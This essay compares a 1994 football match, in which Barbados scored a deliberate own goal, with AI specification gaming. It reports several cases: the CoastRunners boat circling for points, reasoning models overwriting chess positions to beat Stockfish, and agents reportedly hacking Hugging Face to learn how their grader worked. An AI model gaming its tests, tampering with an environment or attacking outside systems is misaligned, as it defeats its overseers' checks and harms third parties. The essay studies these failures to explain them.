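People who write about AI do not seem to use the match as an example, though they often explain reward hacking with other stories from sport. Somebody may well have told this one in a talk or a book, since it is short and funny, but it isn't a standard example in AI as it is in sports economics.

Outside AI, Lenten and Yates both use the match to teach readers about perverse incentives. The use closest to AI is in *Unintended Consequences* (2010), a post about proxies on a higher education blog. Proxies are measurable stand-ins for what somebody wants. Some people respond to a proxy by cheating, but the post uses the match to show that a proxy can also produce the opposite of what its designer expected. An AI researcher would probably want to make much the same point.

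The first reader to comment on that post asked why Barbados wanted overtime when it was winning 2–1. The own goal makes no sense without the group table and some arithmetic, which is a practical drawback of using the match as an illustration. AI has simpler examples. Hasegawa-Johnson's *Reward Hacking*, a lecture for an AI course at the University of Illinois, describes a program that learned to play pinball by nudging the table forever, so that the ball kept passing over one scoring switch.

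*When AIs Start Hacking*, an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, describes a football simulation in which an AI learned to kick the ball out of play, which forced the goalkeeper to throw it back in and leave the goal undefended. *Optimized for Something other than Winning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses cricket, diving in football and memorised chess openings to illustrate Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

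### Between a Lego brick and move 37

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, applies the idea to people as well as AI systems. It gives the example of a student who copies another student's homework to get the right answers.

In the main AI example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

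The example at the other end of their spectrum is move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which David Silver of DeepMind recalls that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake. By convention, players made that kind of move on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo played it on the fifth. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, which was exactly what the designers wanted.

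Krakovna and colleagues place a surprising solution on the spectrum according to how well the specification captures what the designer wanted. They admit they have no objective way to tell good surprises from bad ones.

The organisers almost certainly did not want the own goal, so it belongs nearer to the Lego block, though probably not right at that end. The robot arm left the blocks unstacked, so its designers got nothing they wanted, whereas the Caribbean organisers got a group winner. If they doubled the golden goal to reward teams for winning close matches, or to encourage attacking in extra time, they arguably got that too, since Barbados won a close match with an early goal in extra time. The assumption that failed, that each team would try to score only in the other's net, was too basic for anybody to write down. Krakovna and colleagues note that designers often make such assumptions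 without thinking about them.

AlphaGo also made a trade that resembles the own goal. Hasegawa-Johnson describes move 167 of the same game, which most observers took for a mistake. Later analysis suggested that it made a win by a very small margin much more likely. AlphaGo seemed to give away points, as Barbados gave away a goal, for a better chance of the result that counted. Nobody minded AlphaGo's trade, because a Go player is supposed to aim for a win, even a narrow one.

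### The boat that didn't finish the race

The AI example most worth comparing in detail comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

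The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each circuit to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

| | CoastRunners | Barbados v Grenada |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Finish the race quickly | Score in the opponents' net and defend your own |
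| What counted | Points for hitting targets | Points, then goal difference with golden goals doubled |
| Exploit | Circle around three targets | Score an own goal to reach extra time |
| When it paid | In any race | Late in a match, with a lead one goal too small |
| How it was found | Trial and error in training | Reasoning during the match, or possibly beforehand |

Krakovna and colleagues trace the boat's behaviour to badly designed reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives every state of the game a number, Φ, and rewards each move by the change in that number:

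reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ = Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

If an agent returns to the state it started from, the rewards add up to zero. In CoastRunners, however, a circuit of the lagoon returned the boat to where it had started, with points for three more targets.

Ordinary goal difference behaves like the safe kind of reward. A team that concedes a goal and then scores one is back where it started, because −1 + 1 = 0. Under the double golden goal rule, a team that conceded a goal and then scored a golden goal gained one overall, because −1 + 2 = +1. Barbados led by one, deliberately conceded a goal, then scored a golden goal and won by two. The parallel with the boat is quite close, except that the boat could repeat its circuit indefinitely, while a golden goal ended the match.

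### Where the comparison holds

Barbados obeyed the rules, as the CoastRunners boat did. Its own goal also went against the purpose of the scoring more completely than anything the boat did. Hitting targets is at least part of playing CoastRunners, whereas scoring in football is meant to discourage teams from conceding goals.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out that a strong learning algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would miss, so a small error in a specification matters more as algorithms improve. The match is a small human example. Both teams could have worked out the incentives from the same rules, but only Barbados did so in time. If neither team had thought of scoring an own goal, the match would probably have ended 2–1 and nobody would have noticed a problem.

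The match also resembles specification gaming in that the rule worked normally in most circumstances. In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) describes a proxy that correlates with the true objective within a usual range of behaviour. He defines reward hacking as occurring when an AI system pursues the proxy outside that range and does worse at the true objective. The usual range here would be ordinary football, in which nobody scores in their own net on purpose. Laidlaw's remedy is to balance the pursuit of reward against staying close to the usual behaviour. Basketball's ban on deliberate baskets against one's own team works similarly, since it leaves the scoring rules unchanged and forbids the unusual action.

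It is easy to exaggerate how rare the circumstances were. The group table was unusual, but once it stood as it did, the score was fairly likely to cause trouble. At the scoring rate in the earlier model, each team averages 1.45 goals in the first 87 minutes. The chance that Barbados is then leading by exactly one goal is

e^(−2.9) × Σ 1.45^(2*k*+1) / (*k*! (*k*+1)!) ≈ 0.20,

where the sum runs over *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the number of goals Grenada has scored. An organiser who looked at the table on the morning of the match therefore faced roughly a one-in-five chance of a late score that rewarded an own goal. A test on a few ordinary groups would still have missed the fault. CoastRunners is less instructive in this respect, because its lagoon was there in every race.

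### Where it breaks down

OpenAI's agent learned to circle by trial and error, and because training strengthened whatever raised its score, it would have gone on circling in later races. The Barbados players were not trained to score own goals and needed the idea only once. The organisers also removed the incentive by dropping the rule for the final stage. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) argues that AI developers are in a worse position, because they find and fix loopholes by hand while the optimisation pressure on the system increases exponentially. The essay predicts that they will eventually lose. A football rule faces much less pressure, because a few dozen players look for loopholes only when they need one.

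The lack of training matters less for the definition, since a student who copies homework is also gaming a specification without having been through reinforcement learning. But because the match involved no such training, it illustrates how a loophole can make strange behaviour worthwhile and doesn't help much to explain how training turns that behaviour into a habit.

The match fits Goodhart's law less well than OpenAI's boat-racing agent does. OpenAI used the score as a proxy for racing well, and the agent pursued the score. In the match, the organisers used goal difference as a proxy for which team had done best, but Barbados was trying to qualify, a legitimate aim that the organisers wanted every team to have.

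Even that proxy did little obvious harm. Counting only the goals actually scored, each of the three teams won one match and lost one, both by a single goal, so all three finished level on goal difference. Barbados and Grenada also scored three goals each. The doubled goals separated teams that ordinary scoring hardly could, and it is hard to argue that the wrong team went through. The own goal spoiled the last minutes of a match, whereas the boat failed at its whole task.

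In this respect, the match looks more like a company exploiting a tax law than a badly trained agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares AI in general to such a company, which seeks profit and employs lawyers to find legal ways around laws that legislators could not make precise enough. The legislature didn't give the company its aim, just as the Caribbean organisers didn't give Barbados the wish to qualify. AI developers have more control because they choose the reward that shapes what the system pursues, so they are more to blame when the reward is wrong.

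The match also had two opponents who adapted to each other. The targets in CoastRunners did not move out of the boat's way. In Bridgetown, each team's best response changed with what the other did. Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that research on multi-agent AI has largely failed to deal with problems of this kind. He lists five:

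- accidental steering
- coordination failures
- adversarial misalignment
- input spoofing and filtering
- goal co-option or direct hacking.

Adversarial misalignment seems the closest fit, since Barbados profited from Grenada's failure to foresee what its opponent might do. Grenada's players also had a coordination problem when they did not know which net to attack. Direct hacking has no counterpart in the match, because nobody tampered with the group table or bribed the referee.

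So the match is a poor model of a single agent that optimises a fixed score. It may be a better model of several AI systems competing under one set of rules, where one system's exploit changes what the others should do.

### Players and models that understand the intent

The players knew what football was for, whereas the AI agent steering the boat had no concept of a race. There is no reason to think anybody on the Barbados side would have disagreed with Clarkson's complaint that a team is supposed to score against its opponents.

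*When AIs Start Hacking* says this lack of understanding is why AI systems reward hack. They don't think in terms of the context, norms and values that people take for granted. Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* reports Schneier's example of a programmer who trained a robot vacuum cleaner not to trigger its front bumper sensors, and it learned to drive backwards. If reward hacking required this kind of ignorance, Barbados would be a bad example of it.

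That explanation fits language models less well, because developers train them on huge amounts of human writing, including a lot about what games and tests are for. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) uses the term "situationally-aware reward hacking" for exploits in which a model uses knowledge of its own situation, including how people train and evaluate it.

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), which Hasegawa-Johnson summarises, researchers told language models to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program. Some models that reason at length before they act started a second copy of Stockfish for advice, replaced their opponent with a weaker version or overwrote the position on the board. Weaker models cheated only when the researchers prompted them to. This is some evidence that ignorance of the rules did not cause the cheating,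 since one might expect ignorance to make the weaker models cheat more. However, the weaker models may have lacked the skill to cheat without prompting.

A more serious case followed in July 2026. Victoria Krakovna's *Was the HuggingFace hacking incident scheming?* (2026) recounts how agents inside OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to learn how the grader in their evaluation worked. About a thousand agents coordinated the attack through a message board they had improvised. EHO Musings' *Alignment and Reward Hacking (OpenAI/HuggingFace)* (2026), a newsletter on reports about the incident by OpenAI and the evaluation organisation METR, concludes that misalignment had led to reward hacking.

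These cases make the comparison between the footballers and AI much closer. An agent that looks for the grader is treating the score as separate from the task, as Barbados did with the group table. But this does not show that the agent knew its developers would object. To show that, researchers would have to ask it or find the objection in its written reasoning. A model that can correctly describe what the test's author wanted and games the test anyway would be very similar to the Barbados players, however differently the two think.

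Another difference is that the AI systems in the recent cases broke rules, while Barbados did nothing that the Laws of the Game prohibited. Overwriting a chess position breaks the rules of chess, even if it satisfies an instruction to win, and hacking another company breaks far more important rules. Anyone who uses the match to explain reward hacking in current models should probably add that it is a mild case.

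### Reward or environment

Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes of surprising AI behaviour and sorted them into overlapping groups. In one group, an AI system games its training signal by finding a solution that meets the task's literal requirements. In another, it does something its developers thought was impossible by breaking a constraint they had intended the environment to impose. The boat fits the first group. A simulated walking robot that Krakovna and colleagues describe fits the second better, because it exploited errors in the simulated physics to hook its legs together and slide along the ground.

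In reinforcement learning terms, the fault behind the own goal lay in how the reward and the environment worked together. The group table counted one goal as two, which was part of the reward, and a level score led to extra time, which was part of the environment because it determined what happened next. The own goal broke no constraint, since football has always allowed own goals to count.

Krakovna and colleagues would count both the scoring and the format as part of the specification, which they take to include the choice of training environment as well as the reward. This broader usage suits the match better, because an organiser who checked only one of the two could have missed the problem. Counting a golden goal double might have seemed harmless, since a golden goal already won the match, and the format was an ordinary period of extra time.

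### What one story can establish

The match is good evidence that people who follow a simple rule can end up doing the opposite of what the rule-makers wanted, since one clear case is enough to show that this can happen. A reader of *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a 2018 post that introduced a public list of AI cases, values concrete examples for the same reason, as a "proof of concept" when explaining safety problems. The list had about 60 entries by 2020.

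Neither the match nor the list shows how common these failures are. People add a case to the list because something went wrong, and nobody keeps a matching list of specifications that worked. Similarly, hardly anyone would remember the double golden goal rule if Sealy had not scored. The rule settled only five matches, one of them bad, which is too few to estimate a failure rate.

The AI evidence has had a similar weakness. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems would game specifications to some degree, but most of the clear examples came from toy environments such as CoastRunners. A few deployed systems had caused harm, mainly through bias and misinformation, but none had caused a catastrophe. The review found it unclear whether the problem would become serious enough to threaten humanity's existence. The Hugging Face incident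 makes it harder to dismiss specification gaming as a problem confined to video games, but it is also a single case.

Dharna and colleagues got 16 of their 26 anecdotes directly from the scientists involved, and they mostly left out staged tests of whether a model would deceive or coerce people. This makes the collection good evidence that surprising exploits turn up in many kinds of AI research without anyone trying to provoke them. It can't show how often they turn up, because Dharna's team chose the anecdotes for being surprising. Experiments like the chess one are better for measuring that, since researchers can give many models the same task repeatedly and count how often each cheats.
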